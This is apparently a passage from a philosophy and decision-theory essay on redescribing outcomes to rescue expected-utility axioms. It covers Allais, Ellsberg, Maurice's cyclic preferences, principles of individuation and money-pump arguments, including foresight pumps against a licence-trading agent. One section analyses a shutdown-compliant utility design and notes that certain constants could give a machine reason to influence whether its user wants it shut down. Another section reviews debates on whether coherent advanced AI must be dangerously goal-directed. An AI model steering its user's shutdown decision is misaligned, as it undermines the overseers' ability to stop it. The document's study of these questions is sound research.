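If the same ball settles both lotteries, counting disappointment as part of the outcome explains the paradox, but it makes the value of drawing ball 11 depend on what the other balls pay, which the sure-thing principle rules out. Counting regret instead is consistent with the principle but doesn't explain the paradox.

A defender could count the shortfall as part of the outcome, so that the agent maximises expected utility over pairs of a prize and a shortfall. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would then require the agent to rank every lottery over such pairs, including one that is certain to give "0, and 139 million less than the lottery's average". No such lottery is possible, because a lottery that is certain to give 0 has an average of 0.

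### Complaints about redescription, and a reply

Baccelli and Mongin make three complaints about redescription, and all three apply to the story about regret. The story is incomplete, because it adds regret to the outcomes of one ball and leaves out ten others. It is logically trivial, because it saves the principle only by making it no longer apply. Baccelli and Mongin would want the principle, together with the preference for p₁, to imply the preference for q₂. The story is also isolated from the rest of decision theory, which already has worked-out theories of regret and disappointment to check it against. They compare redescription to dismissing a failed experiment on the ground that the conditions of the law were not met, which may be true but leaves the result unexplained.

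Their remedy is to develop each redescription with the existing tools and see whether it holds up. The Allais paradox fails this test completely, but Sen's examples partly pass. Theories of choice under norms and under uncertainty accommodate them, and the only remaining objection is triviality.

The case that comes closest to success is a problem from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to one on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", although the second pair of bets only adds yellow as a winning colour. The helpful redescription changes the states by separating the urn's composition from the number painted on the ball drawn. In the theories that Baccelli and Mongin favour, the agent works out the value of a bet for each possible composition, applies a curved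 function to that value, and averages the results. Suppose that the red ball is number 1, each of the others is equally likely to be black or yellow, and the function is the square root of the chance of winning. Then red scores 0.58 and black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80, so the puzzling preferences follow from the theory. However, the outcomes are still plain sums of money, and the agent maximises expected utility at each of the two levels but not overall.

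The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that much of this dispute is verbal. *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* points out that economists want to predict what consumers buy, and that a utility function over material goods is useful for that purpose. Philosophers mostly want a general theory of how to act on one's goals, whatever they are, and for them an outcome includes everything the agent cares about from the start. On this view, "100 million francs" was never the correct description of the outcome, and mentioning regret or politeness does not change the outcome. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour then fits expected utility theory, since an agent's only goal could be to behave in that way.

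This seems a good answer to the charge that finer descriptions are ad hoc. It also concedes the main point about context-indexed preferences, that if every pattern of choice satisfies the axioms under some description, we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that its choices do. The interesting information is what the agent cares about. Some philosophers would go further and limit which redescriptions are allowed. Schwarz rejects this proposal, which the next section discusses.

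### Caring about the context, or being changed by it

It helps to distinguish context-relatedness, where the agent cares about the situation, from context-variance, where the situation changes what the agent cares about. In *Reason-Based Rationalization*, Dietrich and List (2013) give a model that combines a function M, which picks out the set M(K) of properties that motivate the agent in each context K, with a single preference relation over bundles of properties. The agent sees each option as the bundle of that option's properties that are in M(K), and chooses an option with the best bundle.

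Their examples involve a basket of fruit. Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and otherwise prefers bigger fruit. Size and politeness motivate her in every context. Faced with two small apples and one big banana, she sees each apple as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}, and she takes an apple. Chocoholic Coco does not mind which fruit he gets unless the basket contains a chocolate-covered one. The smell then makes him hungry, and he takes a largest fruit. Size motivates him when there is chocolate, and otherwise no property does.

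Pauline's preference is about outcomes. Whether she took the last banana is part of how things turned out, and it matters to her in every context. She could say before seeing the basket that she would rather take a small apple politely than a big banana rudely. By contrast, the smell of chocolate determines whether Coco cares about size, but he need not care about the smell itself. His motivation gives him no basis for comparing a big fruit beside some chocolate with a big fruit on its own.

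Even so, Dietrich and List prove that one can rewrite any model with context-variance as a model without it that yields the same choices. For Coco, the presence of chocolate becomes a property that he always cares about. He ranks bundles with chocolate by size and is indifferent among bundles without chocolate. The proof shows that such redescription is possible for every agent that fits their model. But the preference relation in the rewritten model may leave bundles from different contexts unranked, whereas expected utility theory requires a ranking of all bundles.

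Dietrich and List also warn that the two models can predict different choices in new contexts, and that the rewritten model may be a poor account of the agent's psychology. They suggest using evidence other than choices, such as what people say or how their brains respond to particular properties. Self-reports have limits, since people may know which properties they care about in a situation without knowing what made them care.

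In the licence case, the session version is like Pauline and the year-end version is like Coco. One could also redescribe the year-end agent's outcomes to include the session of its last choice. Suppose "A, chosen while coding" and "B, chosen while writing" are equally good ways to end the year, and each is 3 credits better than ending with the other licence after a last choice in the same kind of session. The agent holds B, and during a coding session the seller offers to swap it for A permanently, for 1 credit. An agent with the rewritten ranking would refuse, because it can reach an equally good outcome for free by keeping B and turning down a swap in the next writing session. The actual year-end agent accepts, because while coding it values ending the year with A 3 credits more than ending it with B. The rewritten ranking therefore matches the agent's choices in each context taken on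 its own, but wrongly implies that the agent would refuse this swap.

### Outcomes that include what would have happened

Regret depends on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and so does harm, on a common understanding of it. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) include what would have happened in the outcome. For example, a physician can give a patient an experimental drug or the standard treatment. A standard utility function depends only on the treatment and on whether the patient survives. A counterfactual utility function also depends on whether the patient would have survived under the other treatment. It can therefore assign lower utility to killing a patient with the drug than to failing to save one by withholding it.

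An outcome in this theory is a choice and the results of every available choice, including those the agent did not make. Koch and colleagues apply the four axioms to lotteries over these larger outcomes, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem carries over directly. They also identify the extra axiom that restores standard utility. Roughly, it requires the agent to be indifferent between two prospects that involve the same choice for the same kind of person, with the same chances for its actual results, whatever the other choices would have led to.

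They were answering critics who thought such utilities incoherent. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagined a game of Russian roulette with a choice of two lotteries, one with a 1/6 chance of death and the other with a 1/7 chance. Suppose that surviving the riskier lottery counts 1 if the safer one would have been fatal, and that surviving the safer lottery counts only ½ if the riskier one would have been fatal. If the two results are independent, the riskier lottery has an expected utility of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the safer one ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42, so the agent picks the riskier lottery.

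Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can make sense in other cases. A judge may think that cash bail would prevent about 14% of defendants from being rearrested and cause about 12% to be rearrested. The judge might reasonably give double weight to the harm that the court causes. The strange result therefore comes from a strange utility function, and a standard utility function can be just as strange.

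Other critics have pointed to cycles. Let lottery a pay 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, b pay 1, 6 or 8, and c pay 3, 5 or 7. An agent that only wants to do better than the option it rejected prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, because with independent draws each beats the next with probability 5/9. If outcomes are only payments, this violates transitivity. As with the cake, including the rejected option in the outcome removes the cycle, because "a when the alternative was b" and "a when the alternative was c" are then different outcomes. Transitivity holds because the three comparisons no longer share any item, and that alone does not show whether a trader could profit by offering the three swaps in turn.

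Koch and colleagues also apply their theory to a relative of the Allais paradox. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. A utility function with a heavy penalty for regret reproduces both choices. Koch and colleagues treat the lotteries as independent draws, whereas Baccelli and Mongin, who found that regret failed to explain the Allais paradox, used an urn in which one ball settles both lotteries. Baccelli and Mongin note that a well-known regret theory recovers the paradox by assuming independence. So whether regret explains such choices depends on how people imagine the two draws to be connected, which a list of prizes and chances does not specify.

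### Shutdown instructions

In each of these cases, someone starts with an agent's preferences and looks for a description that fits them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, instead start with a list of what a machine with an off switch should do, and prove that only a utility function that depends on the context can produce this behavior.

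The machine maximises a utility function ν, which is meant to be its user's. Each act has two parts: a, whether the machine shuts down, and x, what it does about its task. There are three requirements.

- If the user wants the machine off, blocking the shutdown is always worse than complying.
- If the user wants the machine on, causing a shutdown is always worse than complying.
- Preferences about the task do not depend on whether the machine shuts down, and preferences about shutting down do not depend on the task.

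The independence of task and shutdown implies that utility is a sum, ν(a, x) = ν₁(a) + ν₂(x). If ν₁ is the same whatever the user wants, there are three cases. If ν₁ is higher for staying on, then for any given task the machine gets more utility by blocking a shutdown that the user wants. If ν₁ is higher for shutting down, the machine gets more utility by causing a shutdown that the user does not want. If ν₁ is equal for both, complying gives the machine no more utility than not complying. So ν₁ has to change with what the user wants.

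Benavoli and colleagues propose a bonus γ for doing as the user wishes, large enough to outweigh anything the machine could gain on its task. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. With three such tasks at stake, the possible gain is 30 and the bonus is too small. Since the number of tasks has no limit, they replace the bonus with a strict order of priority, which means giving up the continuity axiom. The machine then compares acts by compliance first and uses the task only to break ties.

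They also point out that if the training examples of human preferences omit what the user wanted at the time, the machine will learn whichever preference was more common, for or against shutdown, and apply it everywhere.

The dependence on context here is like Pauline's. The preference between staying on and shutting down reverses with the user's wishes, but a constant concern to do what the user wants explains both preferences. What the user wants is also a fact about how things turn out, so it naturally belongs in the outcome.

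The result takes the user's wish as given. All three requirements compare acts under the same wish, so they do not determine how the machine ranks being told to stop against being told to carry on. The machine would still meet them if any constant were added to the utility of every act under one of the two wishes. These constants are the separate zero points b_c of the general construction. They do not change the machine's choices while it cannot affect what the user wants. If it can, and the constants make one instruction better for it than the other, it has a reason to influence the user. Benavoli and colleagues' formula treats the two instructions alike, but their requirements would also allow a formula that does not.

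## Which differences of context may count

The method of redescription sets no limit on what a modeller may include in an outcome. An outcome can include the kind of session, the rejected options, what would have happened otherwise, or even the minute of the day. If every difference between two situations makes their outcomes different, any behaviour satisfies the axioms. Philosophers call this the emptiness problem.

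### A utility function for any behaviour

The proof gives the number 1 to whatever the agent chose in its exact situation and 0 to everything else. To cover a series of choices, let h be everything that has happened up to some point, including the agent's own actions, and let f(h) be the action that the agent takes next. Treat each complete history as an outcome, with

u(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one that f gives, and u(history) = 0 otherwise.

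An agent that acts on f gets a history worth 1, however chance events turn out, so its expected utility is 1. No other way of acting can do better, because no history is worth more than 1. The agent therefore maximises expected utility, and a ranking of prospects by the expected value of u satisfies all four axioms.

The proof works for any f, provided that u scores whole histories. If the agent instead earned a point for each correct action, it might do better to depart from f once in order to last longer and earn more points. For example, the year-end agent, which pays 2 credits to go from licence B to A and back, maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly that history and 0 to the one in which it keeps B and its credits.

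Decision theorists noticed the danger when they discussed attempts to explain away the Allais paradox by redescribing outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin recount Howard Raiffa's complaint in 1968 that after such a redescription "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 Amos Tversky wrote that, unless the interpretation of consequences is constrained, the theory is empty both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for it. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larsson made a similar complaint about Savage's axiom P4, and asked for a balance between redefining consequences and letting a violation stand. In the early 1990s the philosopher John Broome used the problem to argue that we cannot tell consistent preferences from inconsistent ones without judging what it is reasonable to want.

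In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah applied the same construction to a debate about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent, and some readers concluded that any highly intelligent system must pursue goals in a way that is dangerous to people. Shah pointed out that a robot that only twitches on the floor also maximises expected utility, for a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch at the exact point in history where it occurs. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Shah with the general point that an agent's utility function could always rate its actual history above every other. Shah thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems anyway, and objected only to deriving this from theorems about utility.

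Richard Ngo largely sided with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), and asked whether a coarser description of outcomes would help. If outcomes are momentary states of the world, someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco has cyclic preferences. If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may simply like round trips. But momentary states leave out some ordinary aims. An author may want somebody to read her book in every one of the next thousand years, and the state of the world at any single moment isn't enough to determine whether she succeeded. Even with states as outcomes, an agent that is indifferent between all of them can do anything without inconsistency. Ngo later lost confidence in these two definitions, but still stood by the post's general argument.

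We could also count two histories as the same outcome unless some process that shapes agents, such as a training procedure, would treat them differently. No likely training procedure rewards one random sequence of twitches over another, so this rule would exclude the twitching robot's special utility function. The claim about optimised agents would then have some content, but that content would come from facts about training rather than from the axioms.

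### What an observer can excuse

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour does not show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. For example, two couples may be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the rest and the other unable to agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars' behaviour is the same, but Grace expects the couple who disagree to eventually decide and drive off.

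Grace's more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. These choices would make sense if the assistant wanted exactly this sequence, or a price with a larger sum of prime factors, and it might have. But if it actually wants the user to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, then it is incoherent even if someone else can find a way to excuse its choices. (Grace also claims that such agents face pressure to reform, which a later section discusses.) She concedes, however, that a creature whose preferences depend on the day, valuing a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other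 days, is not incoherent and faces no obvious pressure from within to change.

Ngo answered, in a comment under Grace's post on LessWrong, that this only moves the problem, because Grace does not explain which internal features are preferences. Her one attempt, in a footnote, again appeals to a tendency to act in certain ways. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and people obviously have something like health, but nobody knows what a real person's health points would be. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such a score would still greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought it would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, and that utilities could mislead designers of AI in the same way.

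Shah replied to Grace that her argument works for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, but that this premise assumes much of what the original argument was supposed to prove.

Ngo seems right that there is no general way to infer preferences from a mechanism. But if preferences are dispositions, as Davidson and colleagues and Gustafsson hold, we can still learn more about them than past choices show. For example, we could offer the gym assistant the full $5 membership and the evening-only $6 membership side by side. If it takes the cheaper and better one, its earlier purchases look like a mistake. A determined defender could answer that the side-by-side offer is a new situation with new outcomes, so the two sets of choices do not conflict. Ruling out this answer requires a principle about which differences between situations make their outcomes different.

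### Maurice

Broome's standard example is a man called Maurice, whose case Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. (Turning down the mountains for Rome strikes him as cultured.) With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences are

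H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

Now split "home" in two. Let H_R be staying at home after turning down Rome, and H_M staying at home after turning down the mountains. His preferences become

H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M,

and the cycle has gone. Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would fit, with cowardice costing him 3.

Given Maurice's three original preferences, transitivity now requires him to prefer H_R to M, R to H_M, and H_R to H_M as well. Nobody can offer him any of these choices as a simple pair. If the alternative to staying at home is mountaineering, then staying at home is H_M, not H_R. If both options are staying at home, he turns down neither Rome nor mountaineering, so neither option is H_R or H_M.

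Yet the whole repair depends on the preference between H_R and H_M. Suppose that Maurice were indifferent between them. Then

M ≻ H_M ∼ H_R ≻ R ≻ M,

and he would be going round in a circle again.

James Dreier, in *Rational preference* (1996), accepted that some preferences of this kind cannot guide a choice and called them non-practical, but thought that people can still find out which ones they have. Maurice can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. Filipović grants that such preferences make sense, because Savage's theory already relies on acts that nobody could carry out.

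A choice between invitations would come close to a real test. Suppose a friend will invite Maurice either to Rome or to the mountains, and lets him choose. Maurice expects that he would decline Rome and accept the mountains. Asking for the Rome invitation therefore leads to H_R and asking for the mountain invitation leads to M, so his choice shows how he ranks the two. The test fails only if he thinks avoiding the mountain invitation is also cowardly, because there is then a third way of staying at home to consider.

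The agent in the session version of the licence case is in a similar position. Its offers always concern one session at a time, so it never has to choose between coding with A and writing with A. But it cannot be indifferent between those two and also between coding with B and writing with B. If it were, then

coding with A ≻ coding with B ∼ writing with B ≻ writing with A ∼ coding with A,

which is a cycle. A single ranking for this agent therefore needs some preference across sessions that its swaps never reveal.

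Splitting an outcome removes a cycle even when the agent, unlike Maurice, has no understandable reason for his preferences. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor whose only objective is a higher return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault and hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. Counting "Fiat rather than Renault" and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" as different outcomes makes his preferences transitive, and the same step removes any other cycle.

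### Four principles of individuation

A principle of individuation states when two descriptions pick out different outcomes. Lara Buchak collected three such principles in 2013, one from Broome's text and two drawn from less explicit remarks by Dreier and Philip Pettit. Gustafsson has since added a fourth.

- Justifiers (Broome): two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in some way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
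- Actual preferences (from Dreier): two outcomes are different if and only if the agent in fact prefers one to the other.
- Desired properties (from Pettit): two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid.
- Rational indifference (Gustafsson): two outcomes are the same if and only if it would be irrational not to be indifferent between getting the one for certain and getting the other for certain.

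The table applies each principle to a pair of descriptions from each case and asks whether they are different outcomes.

| | Maurice: home after declining Rome, or after declining the mountains | Session version: A while coding, or A while writing | Year-end version: ending with A after choosing it while coding, or while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifiers | Different, if the refusal really is cowardly | Different, since A is the better licence only for coding | Same, since A is worth no more either way |
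| Actual preferences | Different, if Maurice prefers one | Different, if the agent prefers one | Same, since the agent does not mind |
| Desired properties | Different, if he wants to avoid cowardice | Different, since the agent wants the right licence for the job | Same, since both give it the same licence |
| Rational indifference | Different, unless it is irrational to care about the refusal | Different | Probably the same |

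All four principles support the earlier verdict that a single ranking fits the session agent but not the year-end agent. They differ in how they treat an agent that, in every session, really minds having chosen its final licence while coding. The principles based on actual preferences and desired properties allow the extra outcomes for this agent. Under the other two, someone has to judge whether its concern is reasonable.

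Broome bases that judgement on goodness. A fact is a justifier if it makes the outcome better or worse, and cowardice plausibly does. Broome also offers an equivalent rule that leaves the descriptions unchanged and requires an agent to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in any justifier. Under this rule, if declining the mountains is not really cowardly, Maurice must be indifferent between H_R and H_M, and the cycle returns.

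The main difficulty is saying what counts as a justifier. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly if he had just turned down a trip to real ones. Whether feeling silly is a justifier depends on whether it makes staying at home worse in a way that supports a preference, which is what the principle was meant to settle. If silliness counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of one pairing does not. Dreier also objects, and Baccelli and Mongin agree, that a good reason somebody could have had does not make an agent consistent if he acted without it. If Maurice never thought about cowardice and failed to notice that his preferences form a cycle, he is inconsistent.

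That objection favours the principle of actual preferences, which Baccelli and Mongin think is the best of Buchak's three principles. Its weakness is that it needs evidence of how the agent distinguishes outcomes, which can be hard to get. Dreier would ask the agent. This may work for a dinner guest, but Baccelli and Mongin think it is fruitless to ask someone who makes Allais's choices whether drawing ball 11 and winning nothing is a different outcome in each lottery. She may not understand the question, and saying that she feared regret would not settle how she distinguishes the outcomes.

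It can also be hard to know which comparison to ask about. Mamou, in *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), describes Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for other reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. Asking whether she would rather stay at home without cowardice than go to the mountains misses her reason, because the outcome that needs to be split in two is Rome rather than home. Dreier could reply by testing every such comparison, but Mamou thinks it implausible to ask so much of people before they can call themselves rational.

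The principle of actual preferences has another defect, which matters for the licences. It treats outcomes that the agent cannot compare as one outcome, because the agent prefers neither. Suppose the session agent has no view on how coding with A compares with writing with A, or how coding with B compares with writing with B. The principle then merges each pair, leaving just A and B, and the agent prefers A to B in one session and B to A in the next. The agent's preferences therefore count as contradictory, although the agent has only failed to compare different kinds of work.

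Pettit's properties avoid this result. The agent wants to have the right licence for the job, and coding with A and writing with A differ in this respect, so they remain different outcomes even if the agent cannot rank them. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the principle of desired properties is independent of the principle of actual preferences, because the properties an agent wants are its reasons for its preferences, so both principles should lead to the same redescription. The licence example shows that this is not quite right for an agent with incomplete preferences. The more serious objection is that almost anything can be a property that somebody wants or wants to avoid, as Herb wants to avoid the property "offered alongside Volkswagen".

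Gustafsson also introduced rational indifference to deal with a problem that incomparable outcomes raise for Broome's principle. Two outcomes might be so unlike that it would be irrational to rank them at all. No preference between them would then be rational, so Broome's principle would count them as the same outcome, while Gustafsson's counts them as different.

A coffee drinker who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not of one is a puzzle for this principle. If she must be indifferent between cups that taste the same to her, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, but one is not the same as three. Gustafsson answers that she can tell the first two cups apart indirectly, by comparing each with the third, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps do not.

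The principle mainly stops agents from escaping money pumps by redescribing outcomes. An agent could refuse the corrupt dean's last offer if it preferred contract B to "contract A for a fee, when I could have kept A for free". Gustafsson argues that this preference is irrational because the chance to keep A for free has gone by then, and caring about it for its own sake is like caring about any other sunk cost. The same applies to sticking to a plan merely because one once adopted it. Caring about the session in which one chose a licence looks much the same, although Gustafsson does not discuss that case.

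The money pump cannot show that these preferences are irrational, because it works only on agents who lack them. The argument therefore needs independent grounds for calling certain concerns irrational. Gustafsson offers some, and acknowledges that ruling out concerns in this way departs from a purely formal theory of decision.

### Whether a limit judges desires

David Hume held that reason does not judge desires. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome describes two versions of this view. An extreme Humean thinks that neither a single preference nor a combination of preferences can be irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some combinations, such as cyclic preferences, are irrational. Most decision theorists are moderate Humeans, because the axioms of decision theory restrict only how preferences fit together.

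Broome argues that a moderate Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean. Without a limit on redescription, transitivity rules out no pattern of preferences between things that an agent can actually choose. But any limit requires agents to be indifferent between certain outcomes, and a Humean cannot accept such a requirement.

Mamou replies that Broome wrongly expects decision theory to settle how a problem should be described. Every application of the theory assumes that the description already contains everything relevant to the agent. Maurice can describe his problem with three outcomes or with four, but he cannot maintain that both descriptions contain exactly what matters to him. He is irrational on the first description but not on the second, and decision theory does not determine which one is correct. Mamou proposes a separate theory of representation for that purpose,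 and admits that the dispute about Hume could recur there.

Filipović thinks that it would. If the agent's own concerns determine what belongs in the description, the same concerns are used first to divide up the outcomes and then to rank them. An agent that ranks Fiat high in one comparison and low in another has some reason for doing so, and that reason can always be used to split Fiat into two outcomes. Limits that come from the agent are therefore too permissive. Setting limits from outside the agent requires a further theory of what is worth caring about, and such a theory will depend on local facts, such as what people regard as cowardly.

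This seems too quick about the agent's own concerns. A context can change what an agent wants without being anything the agent cares about, as when the smell of chocolate makes Chocoholic Coco hungry. The year-end agent, likewise, does not care in which session it made its choice. Its reasons lead to opposite rankings, but they do not divide "A at the end of the year" into two outcomes. So the principle of actual preferences does exclude something, without judging any desire. A moderate Humean can accept that and also accept Herb, provided Herb really has all the preferences that his four outcomes require. Herb is then odd, but no odder than someone who would rather the world ended than scratch a finger. On this view, however, no series of choices can prove anyone inconsistent without some evidence about what the agent cares about.

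Filipović argues that money pumps cannot decide which description is correct, because a trader deals in goods and does not need to know how Maurice describes them. Maurice will pay to swap a mountain trip for Rome, then Rome for staying at home, and then staying at home for the mountain trip, even though his four-outcome ranking is transitive. Broome regards this as cheating. Maurice paid to stay at home without being a coward, and the trader's next offer, of the mountain trip, turned that into staying at home as a coward, as if the trader had stolen his shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader has no unfair advantage, since he knows nothing that Maurice does not. But the loss proves Maurice mistaken only if what he gave up at the end is the same thing that he bought, which is the point in dispute.

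Filipović proposes giving up finer descriptions. An outcome should be something that one can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer, so staying at home is a single outcome. Stolen money and a gift of the same amount remain different outcomes, because that difference does not depend on the alternatives. Maurice then violates transitivity, and Filipović concludes that transitivity is not a universal requirement of rationality. Some approaches already tie rational choice to its setting, such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's theory of ecological rationality, in which a decision rule is rational if it performs better than other rules in a given environment. Maurice's preferences still form a cycle, but if he finds home, Rome and the mountains all acceptable, he can avoid going round it by taking the first one that comes up and stopping there.

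Filipović calls this a modest proposal and a brief draft, and it leaves much unsettled. Herb can use the same rule with his shares, so it does not distinguish him from Maurice. The ban on finer descriptions also covers only the rejected alternatives. "Licence A, chosen while coding" has a history, as stolen money does, and an agent can end up with it whatever else the seller offered, so someone must still decide whether that history matters. The rule can also leave an agent worse off when nothing is wrong with its preferences. In the session version, an agent that starts with B and finds it acceptable will never swap, and it ends up 5 credits worse off than one that always swaps.

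## Money pumps against preferences that switch with context

Unlike Maurice, the year-end agent cannot say that what it gave up at the end was different from what it had bought. But neither of its rankings contains a cycle, so exploiting it requires a different money pump from the dean's.

### Looking ahead

In this version of the dean's pump, only the last swap carries a fee, and A⁻ is contract A with the fee paid. Mr. S. has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and he also prefers A⁻ to B and C to A⁻. He starts with A. The dean will offer him C, then B if he accepts, then A⁻ if he accepts again.

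If Mr. S. treats each offer as if it were the only one, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice, he takes all three and ends with A⁻. Picking an attractive plan at the start doesn't protect him either if he never asks whether he will stick to it. He might plan to stop at B, but once he holds B he prefers A⁻ and swaps again.

An agent that knows the whole series of offers can use backward induction, predicting its last choice first and working back to the present. At the third offer, Mr. S. would take A⁻ over B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A⁻ instead of C. He prefers C, so he would refuse. Accepting the first offer then leaves him with C instead of A, so he accepts. He makes only that swap and pays no fee.

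This escape works only because the dean gives up after a refusal. In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a trader who repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers. An agent who reasons by backward induction then accepts all three swaps and ends up with A⁻. The weak point is that this reasoning relies on predictions about what the agent would do after refusing an offer it should have accepted. An agent that had just acted irrationally might have reason to doubt that its later choices would be rational.

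Dougherty's argument in *A Deluxe Money Pump* does not need such predictions. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla and a small payment, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each swap makes her better off by her own preferences, whatever she does about the other two, so she accepts all three and ends up with the same three pints and less money. Dougherty admits that this works only for goods that come in units, and only if her preferences between flavours do not depend on how much of each she already has.

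### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works without divisible goods, and even if the agent would no longer trust itself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. The agent has the same cyclic preferences as Mr. S. and starts with A. The exploiter makes up to three offers and stops once the agent accepts one.

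1. Pay a small fee and keep A, which leaves the agent with A⁻.
2. If the agent refuses, swap A for B.
3. If the agent refuses again, swap A for C.

At the third offer, the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. At the second, it would therefore be choosing between B now and C later, and it prefers B. At the first, it is therefore choosing between A⁻ now and B later, and it prefers A⁻. The agent ends up paying to keep A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

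The agent never has to predict what it would do after a mistake. Suppose the agent could rationally refuse the first two offers. It would then still be rational at the third offer and would take C. But it could have foreseen this at the second offer, where it prefers B to C, so refusing B was irrational. An agent that is still rational at the second offer would therefore take B. The agent can foresee this at the first offer, and it prefers A⁻ to B, so it cannot rationally refuse the first offer.

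Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, had described a similar design, in which an agent that uses foresight misses out on free money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz replaced the missed bonus with a fee. In another version they describe, the agent's preferences are strong enough to persist despite a one-cent difference, and a long enough series of offers makes it pay more than a million dollars at the first offer.

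Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether such losses show that cyclic preferences are irrational, although Gustafsson's later book argues that they do. In all of these pumps, as in the dean's, the agent's preferences stay fixed. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz stipulate that an agent that had exchanged A for C would still prefer B to C, and Dougherty assumes that Jones's choices do not change what she later prefers. Some critics object that agents may revise their preferences. Gustafsson agrees that revising them need not be irrational, but replies that an agent that escapes the pump only by adopting new preferences has not vindicated the old ones. That reply seems fair in an argument against cycles, but it does not help against an agent whose ranking switches between offers.

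### Swapping at every change of session

The seller can make little money from the year-end agent within a single session, because once the agent has bought A in a coding session, it will not pay for B until a writing session begins.

Suppose the agent holds B and ten sessions remain in the year, alternating between coding and writing and starting with coding. If the agent considers each offer on its own, it pays 1 credit to swap in every session and ends the year with B and 10 fewer credits. The seller could charge almost 3 credits per swap and take almost 30. In the session version, the same ten payments are worth making because each buys 3 credits of value.

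The dean could pump money from Mr. S. as fast as he could make offers. The seller of licences earns at most one fee each time the session changes, so he can't set the pace unless he also controls when sessions change.

A year-end agent that looks ahead avoids the loss. It knows that the tenth session is a writing session, when it would pay to swap A for B. Buying A earlier would therefore waste money by either ranking, so it refuses every offer and keeps B. If the last session were a coding session, it would pay once and end the year with A. This result is not dominated, because A is worth the fee by the coding ranking.

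### A pump for an agent with foresight

The seller can profit from an agent that looks ahead by charging it for protection against its own later choice. Suppose the year-end agent now holds A and has one coding session left, followed by one writing session. In the coding session, the seller offers to lock in A until the end of the year for 1 credit. If the agent refuses, the seller will offer a free swap of A for B in the writing session.

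The table gives the value of each possible result in credits, counting from the less valued licence with nothing paid.

| Result | Coding ranking | Writing ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A, nothing paid | 3 | 0 |
| A, 1 credit paid | 2 | −1 |
| B, nothing paid | 0 | 3 |

The agent would take B in the writing session, so in the coding session it is choosing between A with 1 credit less, worth 2, and B, worth 0. It therefore pays for the lock. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept A and the credit, which is better by both rankings than what it got. Its result is dominated, even though it knew every offer in advance and predicted its own behaviour correctly.

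This pump works like the Upfront Money Pump. The agent pays at once to prevent a choice it would otherwise make later. Accepting an offer ends the series, so the argument again needs no assumption about trust after a mistake.

The agent in the session version would refuse the lock because it wants B when it is writing. If it were locked into A, it would lose 3 credits of value on top of the fee. Instead, it codes with A, accepts B for free in the next session and pays the seller nothing.

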